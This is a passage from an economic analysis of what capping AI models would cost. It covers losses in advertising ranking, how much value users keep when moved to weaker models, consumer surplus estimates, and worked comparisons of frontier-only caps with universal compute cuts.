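Defining the cap by AI chips would avoid arguments about what a system is for, but many small ranking models could escape it by moving to ordinary processors. The cap's effect would also depend on its unit of measurement. Tencent's model in *LFM4Ads* handles 500,000 queries a second at about 1.45 billion operations each. One H100 at full speed could do that arithmetic, but the model's parameters take up 4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 50 H100s. A limit in FLOP/s would therefore hardly affect the model, while a limit on the number of chips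 could, unless Tencent kept most of the parameters in ordinary memory.

| Scope of the cap | Main activity exposed beyond language-model sales |
|---|---|
| Every trained model on any device | Advertising, feeds, search, specialised systems and phones |
| Every model on AI chips | The larger systems, though some could move to ordinary processors |
| Every model except narrow applications, advertising included | Mainly general-purpose models inside other products |

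### From $20 billion to $500 billion

Under the broadest definition, a low estimate of the loss is about $20 billion a year. It assumes that Meta and Google fall back one generation of ranking models and lose 4 percent of their $506 billion, a percentage close to the gain Kuaishou reported. This estimate fits a deep cut better than a ban. Undoing ten upgrades would raise the loss to about $130 billion, a plausible middle figure for a ban. The high estimate, about $500 billion, counts every dollar that passes through a ranking system, though most of that money would probably survive in some form.

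These figures leave out every other advertising company and all the specialised systems above, so the true range could be higher. Exempting narrow applications, including advertising, would remove nearly all of this exposure. The rest would mainly come from the language models inside Google's products and similar models elsewhere. Google's part would be between $4 billion and $27 billion a year, and a frontier-only cap might already cover some of that.

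## How well can users make do with models below the line?

Users who lost frontier models could probably keep more than 90% of the value on routine work, such as copying figures from invoices into a database. They might keep 50% to 90% on long coding tasks, and less than 50% on some research. Nobody has measured these fractions directly, so the estimates have to come from prices, customers' reactions to new models and discounts, and a few weeks in 2026 when a flagship model disappeared.

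### A tenth of the price for the same score

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) draws on prices and daily token counts for hundreds of models on OpenRouter, and on records of how individual firms use models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It compares quality using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which at the time combined eight tests.

They then estimated how a model's price varies with its score, its developer, its age and whether it is open. At the same score, an open model cost 87 percent less than a closed one, which they round to 90. A model that scored ten points higher on the index cost about two thirds more. By these estimates, customers paid as much extra for a closed model as for about 38 more points. The best model at the time scored a little over 70.

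Despite this gap, open models' share of tokens stayed below 30 percent by the paper's main count, though elsewhere it reports a peak of 45 percent in August 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss abilities that matter to customers, or that customers may value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries and poorer support.

Most customers weren't buying the best closed models. In December 2025 about 90 percent of tokens went to models that scored 60 or less. Programmers used models that averaged 51, and people translating text used models that averaged 32. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation, 17 cents for translation and 16 cents for legal work. Mistakes in legal work can be expensive, so a low price does not prove that quality is unimportant. But someone who already translates with a model that scores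 32 would lose nothing under a frontier-only cap.

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a shorter version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, with the same price gap. According to passages from it quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms used price cuts to move to more capable models, so the average price they paid per token hardly changed. If they had only wanted the same quality for less money, that average would have fallen.

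### What an elasticity for one model leaves out

A price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. The 2025 paper's preferred estimate is −1.11, so a 1 percent price rise reduces the number of tokens bought by about 1.11 percent. The estimate compares companies that host the same open model on the same day, so it measures how readily customers switch hosts, not how readily they give up a model. OpenRouter's software also chooses hosts partly on price, so some of the response involved no decision by a customer. The paper describes its elasticities as preliminary, and the abstract of the journal version doesn't mention them.

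Losing a whole tier of models is different because users also lose the closest substitutes. If Anthropic raises its prices, a customer can move to OpenAI's flagship, but a frontier-only ban would take both flagships off the market. Elasticities get smaller as the group of products gets wider, so the elasticity for all frontier models must be well below that for one host.

A ban is also a far bigger change than the price movements behind any of these estimates. Suppose an elasticity of −1.11 did apply to frontier models as a group. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises,

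Consumer surplus = spending ÷ (2 × 1.11) = 45 percent of spending

If the elasticity is the same at every price,

Consumer surplus = spending ÷ (1.11 − 1) = about 9 times spending

The two answers differ by a factor of 20. Small price changes can't show which is closer to the truth, because the demand curves differ most at prices nobody has ever charged.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper from New York University, comes closest to estimating what happens when a tier disappears. It covers 27 weeks up to February 2026. Individual models' prices barely moved, so Lisk groups each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products and tracks each group's average price. He finds a price elasticity of −0.78 for these products. When one product's price rises by 10 percent, use of another rises by about 1.3 percent if both are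 open or both are closed, and by less than 0.1 percent if one is open and the other closed. The first effect is about 15 times the second, with a plausible range of 10 to 49 times.

The same equations can simulate a ban on all closed models, although Lisk doesn't do this. He assumes that half of all demand lies outside OpenRouter, which leaves open models with about 11 percent of the total and closed models with 39 percent. In this type of model, users of banned models switch to the remaining options in proportion to their shares, so open models would pick up 11 ÷ (11 + 50), or 18 percent, of the displaced use. If only a third of demand lies outside OpenRouter, they would pick up 30 percent.

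In those numbers, "outside OpenRouter" includes buying the same Claude model directly from Anthropic, which a ban would also stop. The simulation doesn't show how many of those customers would then accept an open model and how many would give up. Lisk also treats all closed products as equally close substitutes for each other. His results suggest that a cap would cost much less if it left some closed models on sale, but he did not test whether flagship customers would accept a cheaper closed model.

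### Where a new model's users come from

Developers add models far more often than governments remove them, and each release gives some idea of which models customers treat as substitutes. Fradkin (2025) tracked token counts on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025 in *Demand for LLMs*. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, while use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model below the frontier, quickly overtook all the models Fradkin compared it with, and none of them lost volume. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without visibly taking users from other models, though at first Google offered only a free version with usage limits.

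Demirer and colleagues found the same contrast in their later paper. Use of Claude 3.5 fell by almost as much as use of Claude 3.7 rose. Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from xAI, gained a huge share within a week, while the other leading models kept to their previous trends.

If Claude 3.7's customers had lost it a month later, most would presumably have gone back to Claude 3.5, losing one generation of progress. Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have made new uses affordable, and some of those would probably have stopped without it. A frontier-only cap would mostly set customers back a generation rather than end uses, as long as the previous generation stayed on sale. A line low enough to remove that generation too would send customers to another developer, and few of Anthropic's customers in these studies had come from one.

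Fradkin assumes that nothing else important happened around each release, so a large app joining OpenRouter in the same week would distort the comparison. Removing a model is also not the exact reverse of adding one, because customers who have rebuilt their software around the new model can't always switch back to their old one immediately.

Few firms have a tested replacement ready. On Azure, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several relied on one for over 90 percent of their use. Fradkin found that popular coding and chat apps use a mix of models, but an app has many users, who can each choose their own model.

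### Savings that users pass up

For each closed model in use on OpenRouter, Nagle and Yue looked for an open one that scored higher and cost less, then calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The savings came to between $104 million and $146 million in 2025, or 57 to 80 percent of customers' total spending there. According to MIT Sloan, the switch would also have raised benchmark performance by more than 14 percent.

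To estimate forgone savings across the whole market, they multiplied this by Menlo Ventures' estimate that businesses would spend $35.1 billion in 2025. Their preferred figure is $24.8 billion, and other assumptions give $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

One reading of this result is that customers stay with closed models because of habit, distrust and the trouble of switching. A cap would then force a switch they should already have made, and after some months of disruption most would be no worse off. In the earlier worked example, retained value would be close to 100 percent and the firm would keep the difference in price. The other reading is that benchmarks don't measure something customers value, such as reliability over many steps or good behaviour in unusual cases. Customers would then be paying for a real difference, and losing it would leave them worse off.

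We can't tell from the savings figure which reading is right, because Nagle and Yue, as they acknowledge, compare models only on price and benchmark scores. Open models also do worse on private test questions than on public ones, so some of the models that looked better probably weren't. Even if the first reading is right, society would gain much less than $24.8 billion, because most of that sum would be a transfer from closed developers to users.

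A bank may distrust a model because nobody will accept liability for its errors. Switching to that model would then impose a cost every year, however well the model scores, whereas rewriting prompts and retesting software is a one-time cost.

### Cheap tokens in 2026

The past year allows a better test. Open models were already about 90 percent cheaper in 2025, and their share was so steady at roughly 30 percent that OpenRouter called it an "equilibrium", according to whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. That share then more than doubled. The difference was quality. Tunguz calculates that the best open-weight model rose from 47.5 percent of the frontier score in the first 13 weeks of his data to 70.9 percent in the last 13. Habit can't have been very strong if so many users moved once the models improved, but the timing also suggests that many had stayed away for good reason.

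Worries about Chinese developers didn't stop American businesses from moving to their models. Forkast cites a July CNBC investigation that found Chinese models had reached 46 percent of American businesses' tokens on OpenRouter.

Much of the growth seems to have been new work. Sacra reports that OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled after March while Chinese open models went from a small share to just over half. Nearly half of the new total is still more than the entire original total, so use of all other models must have grown too. Closed models also kept most of the spending. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, had predicted this kind of sorting, with low-value users adopting cheap open models and high-value users staying with premium ones.

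A summer discount on OpenAI's smaller models gives more direct evidence about flagship users. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, with Sol as the flagship, Terra in the middle and Luna as the cheapest. From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter's customers could buy Terra and Luna at half price. On July 30 OpenAI also cut Terra's list price by 20 percent and Luna's by 80 percent, but did not change Sol's. Axios linked the pressure on OpenAI's prices partly to cheap Chinese models. The table uses figures from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, and its last column multiplies the change in tokens by the change in price.

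| Model | Price cut for most of the sale | Daily tokens, compared with before | Daily spending, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | About 1.4 times |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | About 2.2 times |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times | About 1.1 times |

These changes imply elasticities of about −1.1 for Luna and −1.9 for Terra. Both are probably too large in magnitude. The models were less than three weeks old when the sale began, so their usage might have grown anyway, and some buyers may have switched from OpenAI's own service, which didn't offer the extra discount.

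OpenRouter emphasises that three quarters of the share Terra and Luna gained came from other developers. But most of those developers sold more tokens during the sale than before it, so they lost share mainly because total token sales grew.

Sol's customers matter most for a frontier-only cap, and hardly any of them seem to have left. Sol's daily volume rose from 71 billion to 79 billion tokens during the sale, even though Luna's input tokens cost a fiftieth as much and Forkast puts Luna at about 85 percent of Sol's quality. Luna came from the same company and worked through the same gateway, so distrust and technical trouble can't explain much of why customers stayed. Sol's buyers were also paying attention to prices, since its use jumped at once when it got its own half-price sale on August 17.

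Nineteen days is a short time, and new customers for Sol may have hidden some departures, but this is still the best evidence that people who pay for a flagship are buying something they can't get from a model that scores somewhat lower. It fits the second reading for flagship users, though the first reading still fits a good deal of routine work, which moved to cheap models in large amounts once those models were good enough.

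### Three weeks without Fable 5

Users of Fable 5 lost access to it in June 2026 because of an export-control order. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that the company responded by switching both models off for everyone. Less powerful Claude models stayed available.

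*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on an independent blog, tracks weekly input tokens on OpenRouter through this period. Anthropic's volume fell 5 percent, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the release week to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. Its share fell from 20.7 to 17.6 percent because the rest of the market was growing. But Anthropic still processed over a fifth more tokens that week than in the week before Fable 5 came out. Most users evidently went back to older Claude models, as Fradkin's results would suggest.

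The blog gives more weight to the rise of Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 model took 6.7 percent of the market within two weeks. The blog's table shows Z.ai starting from zero, but the blog's daily counts for the previous GLM model imply a share of nearly 2 percent. More importantly, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days after the order. A cheap and capable new model would have won customers anyway, and the data can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the release.

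Some developers who tried GLM-5.2 noticed no difference in their projects, while others complained that it got stuck in loops and invented side tasks. It also used about 42,000 tokens on a job that GPT-5.5 finished with 16,000. If each GLM-5.2 token cost a sixth as much as a GPT-5.5 token, the job would still cost 44 percent as much as it did with GPT-5.5. A cap's effect on users' bills therefore depends on the price of a finished task, and users can save much less than token prices suggest.

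A frontier-only cap would probably cost more than this episode suggests. Customers had had Fable 5 for only three days, could hope to get it back, and could turn to other frontier developers in the meantime. Just after access returned, Willison (2026) thought OpenAI was winning users simply because people were unsure how long they could count on Fable. Under a cap on the whole tier, customers couldn't avoid the limit by switching to another frontier developer.

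The same problem affects bans on a single supplier. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026), but an agency that drops Anthropic can buy a comparable model from OpenAI or Google. We can learn even less from outages, since a customer who expects the service back in an hour may wait.

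### Retained value by task

The price of a flagship sets a rough upper limit on how much of its value users could keep. For a customer who knows about the cheaper model and still pays for the flagship, r can be no higher than the break-even point in the earlier example. In the same notation,

r ≤ 1 − (P − p) ÷ V

After July's cuts, Luna's list price was a twenty-fifth of Sol's. If the work is worth 2.5 times what the customer pays for Sol, r can be at most 62 percent. If it is worth ten times what the customer pays, the limit is 90 percent. An example of the second case is a coding task that uses $20 of tokens and saves a programmer two hours at $100 an hour. The limit doesn't apply to customers who never compared the models, so r may be higher for them.

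Switching to a permitted model hurts users more on long tasks because errors accumulate. In a hypothetical example, the flagship gets each step right 99 percent of the time, the permitted model gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the job.

| Steps in the task | Flagship succeeds | Permitted model succeeds | Value retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 99% |
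| 20 | 82% | 67% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 60% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 36% |

A difference too small to notice in a one-line answer removes almost two thirds of the value of a 100-step task. Benchmarks made of short questions would not detect most of this loss.

Cheap retries can recover some of the loss. At 50 steps, at least one of two independent attempts by the permitted model succeeds 60 percent of the time, about as often as one attempt by the flagship. But someone has to recognise the successful attempt. A programmer can run automatic tests, while a researcher who asks for a new explanation of odd data often can't tell a good answer from a plausible bad one without redoing much of the work. Retries also fail when the problem is beyond the model's ability, because the second attempt then goes wrong in the same way.

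The ranges below are judgements about people who now use a frontier model for the work in question, and the range for research is the least certain. The middle column is for a line just below the flagships, which would leave users with models about six months behind. The last column is for a line at 10^25 training FLOP. In Epoch AI's data from May, the best open-weight model under that line scored slightly below GPT-5, so users would fall back about 15 months unless developers have since built something better within the limit. The figures in the last column therefore apply the six-month loss two and a half times and are rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

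| Work | Retained value, six months behind | Retained value, 15 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, translation, simple chat | 95–100% | 90–100% |
| Drafting, summaries, general questions | 85–95% | 65–90% |
| Long coding tasks with automatic tests | 50–90% | 20–75% |
| Research and other long work that is hard to check | 35–80% | 5–55% |

Many customers already choose models far below the frontier for extraction, translation and simple chat, which is the main evidence that such models are good enough for these tasks. The 5 percent allowance covers extra errors and the effort of switching. Current prices also make switching attractive. Willison lists both Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens. If the line were just below the flagships, customers could probably still buy such models from their current providers.

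The range for drafting starts at 85 percent, which is Luna's quality relative to Sol's. Test scores don't translate directly into value, but a slightly weaker summary is usually still useful, and a person normally reads it before anything depends on it.

The upper end for coding is the 90 percent price limit. The lower end, 50 percent, comes from Anthropic's revenue growth. Its third-quarter revenue was about twice its quarterly average in the first half of the year. If better models caused all of that growth, older models would support only about half of today's spending. New customers and extra computing capacity must account for some of the growth, so 50 percent is a cautious estimate.

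The research range roughly matches the invented example for tasks of 20 to 100 steps without retries. The range is an average over many tasks. For a problem that only the newest model can solve, retained value is zero until a permitted model can solve it.

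## How much of the benefit to users depends on frontier models?

Most of today's benefit probably does not depend on frontier models. On ordinary work, people who had to use a model a year older than the best one would keep roughly 85 to 90 percent of the value they get from AI. That estimate excludes work that only the newest models can do, and nobody has measured how much of the total benefit comes from such work.

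We can't answer this question from the spending shares, because what people pay is so different from what they gain. A free user brings in no subscription revenue but may rely on a chatbot every day, and a firm may save many times what it pays for tokens.

### What chatbots are worth to Americans

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a payment. Each person saw one of seven randomly assigned amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value, $124.50 a month. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. Someone who gives up a paid plan also stops paying for it, so the answers measure consumer surplus, net of what users already pay. Nguyen, in *What is generative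 AI worth?*, uses the same method and puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026.

That is a rough estimate of what a ban on all chatbots would cost American consumers. It could be too high, because people answered a hypothetical question, or too low, because 12 percent refused even $500 and the calculation doesn't count any value above that. It also leaves out most of what employers gain.

Users value AI very unequally. Half of them value it at about $11 a month or less, so together they account for at most 5 percent of the total. A curve of the same type fitted to both the average and the median implies that about 30 percent of users value it at more than $100 a month and receive roughly nine tenths of the surplus. The cost of a frontier-only cap therefore depends mainly on whether this 30 percent needs the strongest models.

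Paying for a subscription is a weak sign that someone values AI highly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that regular users' median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users'. After adjusting for how often people used AI and what they used it for, the difference between paid subscribers and other users was only $2.90. They also found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. However, these comparisons use medians, which are hardly affected by the few people with the highest valuations.

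### Which users get the strongest models

About one in twelve of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pays for it, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). In the American survey, a quarter of users had a paid subscription to some AI tool.

Even most paying ChatGPT users don't chat with OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), free users and those on the cheap Go plan have had GPT-6 Luna since October, while the other plans have had the stronger GPT-6 Sol. In the chat window, only the Pro reasoning option uses Astra, and Pro plans cost up to $500 a month. If the cap covered Astra but not Sol, nearly everyone could keep using the same model in chat.

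For everyday questions, the difference between the free and the paid model can be small. OpenAI tested the previous generation on financial, medical and legal questions that required factual detail. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that answers with at least one factual error were 62 percent less common with Luna, the free model, and 68 percent less common with Sol, the paid one, than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI ran this test itself and measured only factual errors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, however, smaller models are generally less reliable, and the "Think" button for free users only gives Luna more time and doesn't switch them to a stronger model.

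In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to a stronger reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. For those users this worked like a small frontier-only cap. The average value per user was still 27 percent higher in March 2026 than in July 2025. This is weak evidence of the change's effect, because the default models also improved in those months and the survey covered every company's tools.

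A small survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives another hint of what the paid tier adds. It asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would react to a 25 percent price rise. About 44 percent would keep their plan, 22 percent would downgrade, 20 percent would move to a competitor and 14 percent would stop using AI. On a $20 plan the rise is $5 a month, so those who would downgrade or stop are getting less than $5 a month of benefit beyond what they pay. Those who would move to a competitor could still be buying a frontier model, so their answers are not evidence about a cap on the whole tier. Giving up AI over $5 a month makes little sense when free versions exist, which is a reason to distrust answers of this kind.

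### Trials with stronger and weaker models

The best evidence comes from experiments in which people do the same work with models of different strength. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, with one of 13 models or with none. A tenfold increase in a model's training compute made them 12.3 percent faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, who would presumably lose the most if they had to use weaker models.

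*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) extended the method to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average and included correcting a consultant's report and analysing a trial of two web pages. Each task paid $15, and graders with experience in the field could double that for good work. Each person again had one of 13 models or none.

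Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. Part of that reduction probably reflects having any AI at all, because Merali counts people without AI as though they had a model from November 2022. A tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by about 6 percent, but a difference that large would arise by chance about three times in ten, so the trial results are not enough to conclude that compute by itself has an effect.

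With models one year older, a task would take 1 ÷ 0.92 times as long, or about 8.7 percent longer. If an employee costs $60 an hour and does ten hours of AI-assisted work a week, the extra time would be 52 minutes a week and would cost the employer about $226 a month, more than most AI subscriptions. With models six months older, it would cost about $110 a month.

Users in the American survey said AI supported a median of 10 percent and a mean of about 20 percent of their work, or about 200 to 400 hours in a 2,000-hour year. If all 29 million Americans with paid access lost a year of progress, and their time is worth $40 an hour, a very rough estimate is that the extra hours would cost $20 billion to $41 billion a year. That is probably too high, since other research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues finds that AI supports only 1 to 7 percent of all work hours.

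The loss is harder to express as a share of AI's total benefit because the trial's two measures of that total differ widely. Average earnings per minute, before bonuses, were 81 percent higher with AI, but the average time saved was only about 143 seconds on a task of about 1,600 seconds, and that saving could be due to chance. A few fast finishers can produce such a gap between the two measures. For example, if one person finishes a $15 task in 10 minutes and another takes 40, their average rate is $0.94 a minute, although together they earn $0.60 for each minute worked.

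After a one-year step back, users would keep 89 percent of the time saved based on the 81 percent figure, but only 11 percent based on the 143 seconds. They would keep the improvement in quality in both cases, because people's grades rose by about 0.6 points out of seven with AI, regardless of the model's training compute. Quality accounted for 47 percent of the gain in earnings including bonuses, which suggests, as a cautious estimate, that users would keep at least about half the benefit.

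### Six, twelve and twenty-four months

A much larger study supports the milder estimate. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate the answers of 41 models to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an official US list of occupations. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the spring of 2024 to 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of all lengths, it rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

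The table divides the older success rate by the newer one and sets it beside the more favourable reading of Merali's trial.

| Age of best permitted model | Time saving kept, Merali | Success rate kept, Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 95% | 93–94% |
| 12 months | 89% | 86–89% |
| 24 months | 78% | 71–77% |

The two columns agree closely partly by luck, since one measures speed and the other measures acceptable answers. An answer that needs editing still has some value, so the second column may overstate the loss. Neither study covers models released after 2025, and the improvement from late 2025 to late 2026 may have been bigger.

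Changes in the consumer estimate give a rough check on how much of the benefit depends on newer models. Value per user rose by 27 percent between July 2025 and March 2026, then fell slightly by July. If better models caused the whole rise, going back to year-old models would remove about a fifth of the benefit. But some of the rise must come from people learning to use AI well. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports an experiment with 3,750 people in which users' changes to their prompts produced about half the gain from a model upgrade on a task with a fixed goal. On open-ended creative work, most of the gain came from the model.

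Applying the retained shares to the $183 billion requires a guess about who would be affected. If the best permitted model were six months old, free users would probably lose nothing. Paying users receive $47 billion of the surplus if they value AI no more than others do, or about $160 billion if they are exactly the quarter of users who value it most. If the best permitted model were twelve months old, users might also lose the free models, because some of those may be better than last year's flagships. If it were twenty-four months old, the cap would affect everyone.

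| Age of best permitted model | Surplus affected | Yearly loss to American consumers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $47–160 billion | $2–11 billion |
| 12 months | $47–183 billion | $5–26 billion |
| 24 months | $183 billion | $40–53 billion |
| No chatbots at all | $183 billion | $183 billion |

### Work with a minimum capability

These averages can hide tasks that an older model fails completely. A mathematical proof with a false step, or a report of a software flaw that isn't there, may be worthless.

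Merali's trial shows a mild version of this. When graders marked the models' answers without human editing, quality did improve with scale, by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute. The strongest models scored above 6 out of 7, and the weakest scored about 3.5, the same as people working alone. The bonus required a score of 5. A firm that needed work of that standard without human checking could use the strongest models but not the weakest. On these tasks, a model trained with a tenth of the strongest models' compute would still be good enough, scoring about 5.5.

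People who edited the models' drafts averaged scores of about 4.35 whichever model they had. Their edits improved weak drafts but made strong ones worse. The extra quality of frontier models' drafts therefore disappeared when a person made the final edits, and it should matter more as firms let models finish work alone.

Longer tasks also separate strong models from weak ones, though how much depends on the field. In the ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, making a task ten times longer lowered success from 60 to about 53 percent. They also reanalysed a 2025 study of research and software tasks by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, and found a steeper slope, at which the same change would lower success from 60 to about 34 percent. When success falls that steeply, a model a little behind the frontier can fail almost every job above a certain length. The tasks in Mertens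 and colleagues' own data came with all the necessary information and called for answers of at most 700 words, so they exclude the long autonomous work that firms pay most for.

AISI's cybersecurity tests, described earlier, point the same way, but there the open-weight model fell only one version further behind on longer tasks.

OpenAI's product choices suggest that some uses need the flagship. In September 2026 it introduced "dots", agents that keep working towards a user's goal between conversations. It runs them on GPT-6 Astra, although the cheaper GPT-6 Sol handles most paid chats. OpenAI may have found Sol too unreliable for unsupervised work, or it may have wanted to promote Astra. For the first month it let eligible subscribers use dots without reducing their allowances, so early use would not show how much people would pay for dots.

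A first proof or a newly found flaw is good evidence of what a new model can do, but it doesn't show that an older one would have failed. To find out, researchers would have to give the older model the same problem, human guidance and budget. Proofs that a computer can check suit this test especially well because the older model can retry thousands of times, so the cost of each successful result would matter more than the success rate.

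When the older model fails, the loss is often a delay. If a permitted model could find the same proof a year later, mathematicians lose a year's use of the result. But if the task is to find a flaw in a bank's software, a criminal may find it during that year, and finding it later could be worth almost nothing.

Some benefits of frontier models also come at a competitor's expense. A law firm with a stronger model than its opponent may win more cases, and each firm would pay a lot for that advantage. If both lose access to frontier models, neither falls behind the other, so society loses less than the total the two firms would have paid for access.

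### Present benefit and its growth

The ways people use AI support the view that frontier models matter little. In the American survey, 83 percent used it to find information, 55 percent for practical guidance and 54 percent for writing, all of which older models do fairly well. If the newest models were transforming consumers' lives, value per user should have jumped when they came out, but it fell slightly between March and July 2026, even though Anthropic released Fable 5 in June.

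The opposing view is that averages over ordinary tasks miss the source of current gains. Anthropic's revenue doubled within months, and Sol's customers stayed when much cheaper models went on sale. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, concludes that many users will pay more for a significantly better model. On this view, few people do work that needs the strongest model, but that work is so valuable that it will soon account for most of the benefit.

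Both could be right, since one is about the present total and the other about growth. For a cap imposed today, the disagreement is about how much of the present value comes from work that requires a minimum level of capability. Suppose the best permitted model is a year old, ordinary work keeps 88 percent of its value, and work with a capability minimum keeps none.

| Share of value that needs the newest model | Total value kept |
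|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 44% |

For consumers, the share is probably near the top of the table, given how they use AI and how little a paid plan adds to the value they typically get from it. A software company that runs agents for hours at a time could be in either of the last two rows. Such companies are few, but a small group of heavy spenders provides most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, so business users could lose a much larger fraction of their benefit under a frontier-only cap than the public would.

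## Is the narrower cap always the cheaper one?

A frontier-only cap can cost more than a universal one if it is stricter. When both are bans, the frontier ban costs less, because a universal ban removes the same models plus everything users could have switched to. But banning frontier models could destroy more value than cutting all AI use by a fifth.

### A market with 100 units of compute

Suppose the whole AI market uses 100 units of compute, split as follows. The numbers are invented. "Value" means the most users would pay, minus the cost of serving them.

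| Use | Compute | Value per unit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier work | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Ordinary work | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Bulk work | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| All | 100 | – | 640 |

A ban on frontier models moves the first group to permitted models. The group loses 200 of its original 500 in value if it keeps 60 percent, and 50 if it keeps 90 percent. Halving frontier compute moves only 25 units of work, worth 250, so the loss is 100 if the group keeps 60 percent of that value.

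A universal cut of 20 percent leaves 80 units of compute. If providers sell them to the highest bidders, the price rises until bulk users drop out, and society loses the value of bulk work, which is 20. If the law instead cuts the compute for every use by a fifth, society loses 128, of which 100 comes from frontier work, 24 from ordinary work and 4 from bulk work. If the cut is 50 percent and providers sell to the highest bidders, frontier users keep all their compute, while bulk and ordinary work stop.

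| Policy | What disappears | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier ban, 60% retained | 40% of 500 | 200 |
| Frontier ban, 90% retained | 10% of 500 | 50 |
| Frontier compute halved, 60% retained | 40% of 250 | 100 |
| Universal cut of 20%, highest bidders keep compute | Bulk work | 20 |
| Universal cut of 20%, every use in proportion | 20% of 640 | 128 |
| Universal cut of 50%, highest bidders keep compute | Bulk and ordinary work | 140 |
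| Universal cut of 50%, every use in proportion | 50% of 640 | 320 |
| Universal ban | Everything | 640 |

A universal cap that works through prices removes the least valuable uses first. A frontier-only cap restricts work with a high value per unit of compute, but users can switch to non-frontier models. In this market, the frontier ban costs ten times as much as the mild priced cut if users keep 60 percent of the value after switching, and two and a half times as much if they keep 90 percent.

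The table compares only costs, and the mild cut is cheap partly because it achieves less. It leaves every frontier model in service, so it would do little for a government that fears what those models can do.

It simplifies by assuming that each task either gets all its compute or stops, that all tasks in a group are equally valuable, and that people bid what the work is worth to them. It also assumes that users who lose frontier models find spare compute to run the permitted ones, while users under the universal cap can't move to smaller models at all. Each of these assumptions affects the ranking, and the last one affects it most.

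### The retained value at which the ranking flips

Let F be the value of the work that a frontier ban would displace, r its retained value, and U the loss from the universal cap. The frontier ban costs (1 − r) × F, so it is the cheaper of the two when

r > 1 − U ÷ F

With F at 500, the frontier ban costs less than the priced 20 percent cut only if users keep more than 96 percent of the value. That threshold is 74 percent against the proportional 20 percent cut, 72 percent against the priced 50 percent cut, and 36 percent against the proportional 50 percent cut. The frontier ban costs less than a universal ban however much of the value users keep, because U is larger than F at this F.

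A narrow cap can cost more than a broad one set at the same percentage. Halving frontier compute costs 250 × (1 − r), where r is the share of the value users keep, while a priced halving of all compute costs 140. If r is below 44 percent, halving all compute is cheaper, even though it removes twice as many units.

When a proportional cut takes a fraction c of all AI use, the condition depends on only one fact about the market, which is frontier work's share of total value:

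r > 1 − c ÷ (frontier share of value)

That share is 78 percent in the example. If it were 20 percent or less, a frontier ban would cost less than a 20 percent proportional cut at any retained value above zero.

### Prices and equal shares

For a cut of a given size, how compute is shared out can matter more than anything else in the example. Cities must also choose how to share out water in a drought. They usually restrict lawn watering and seldom raise the price of water, although *Comparing Price and Non-Price Approaches to Urban Water Conservation* (Olmstead and Stavins, 2008) concludes that prices are more cost-effective.

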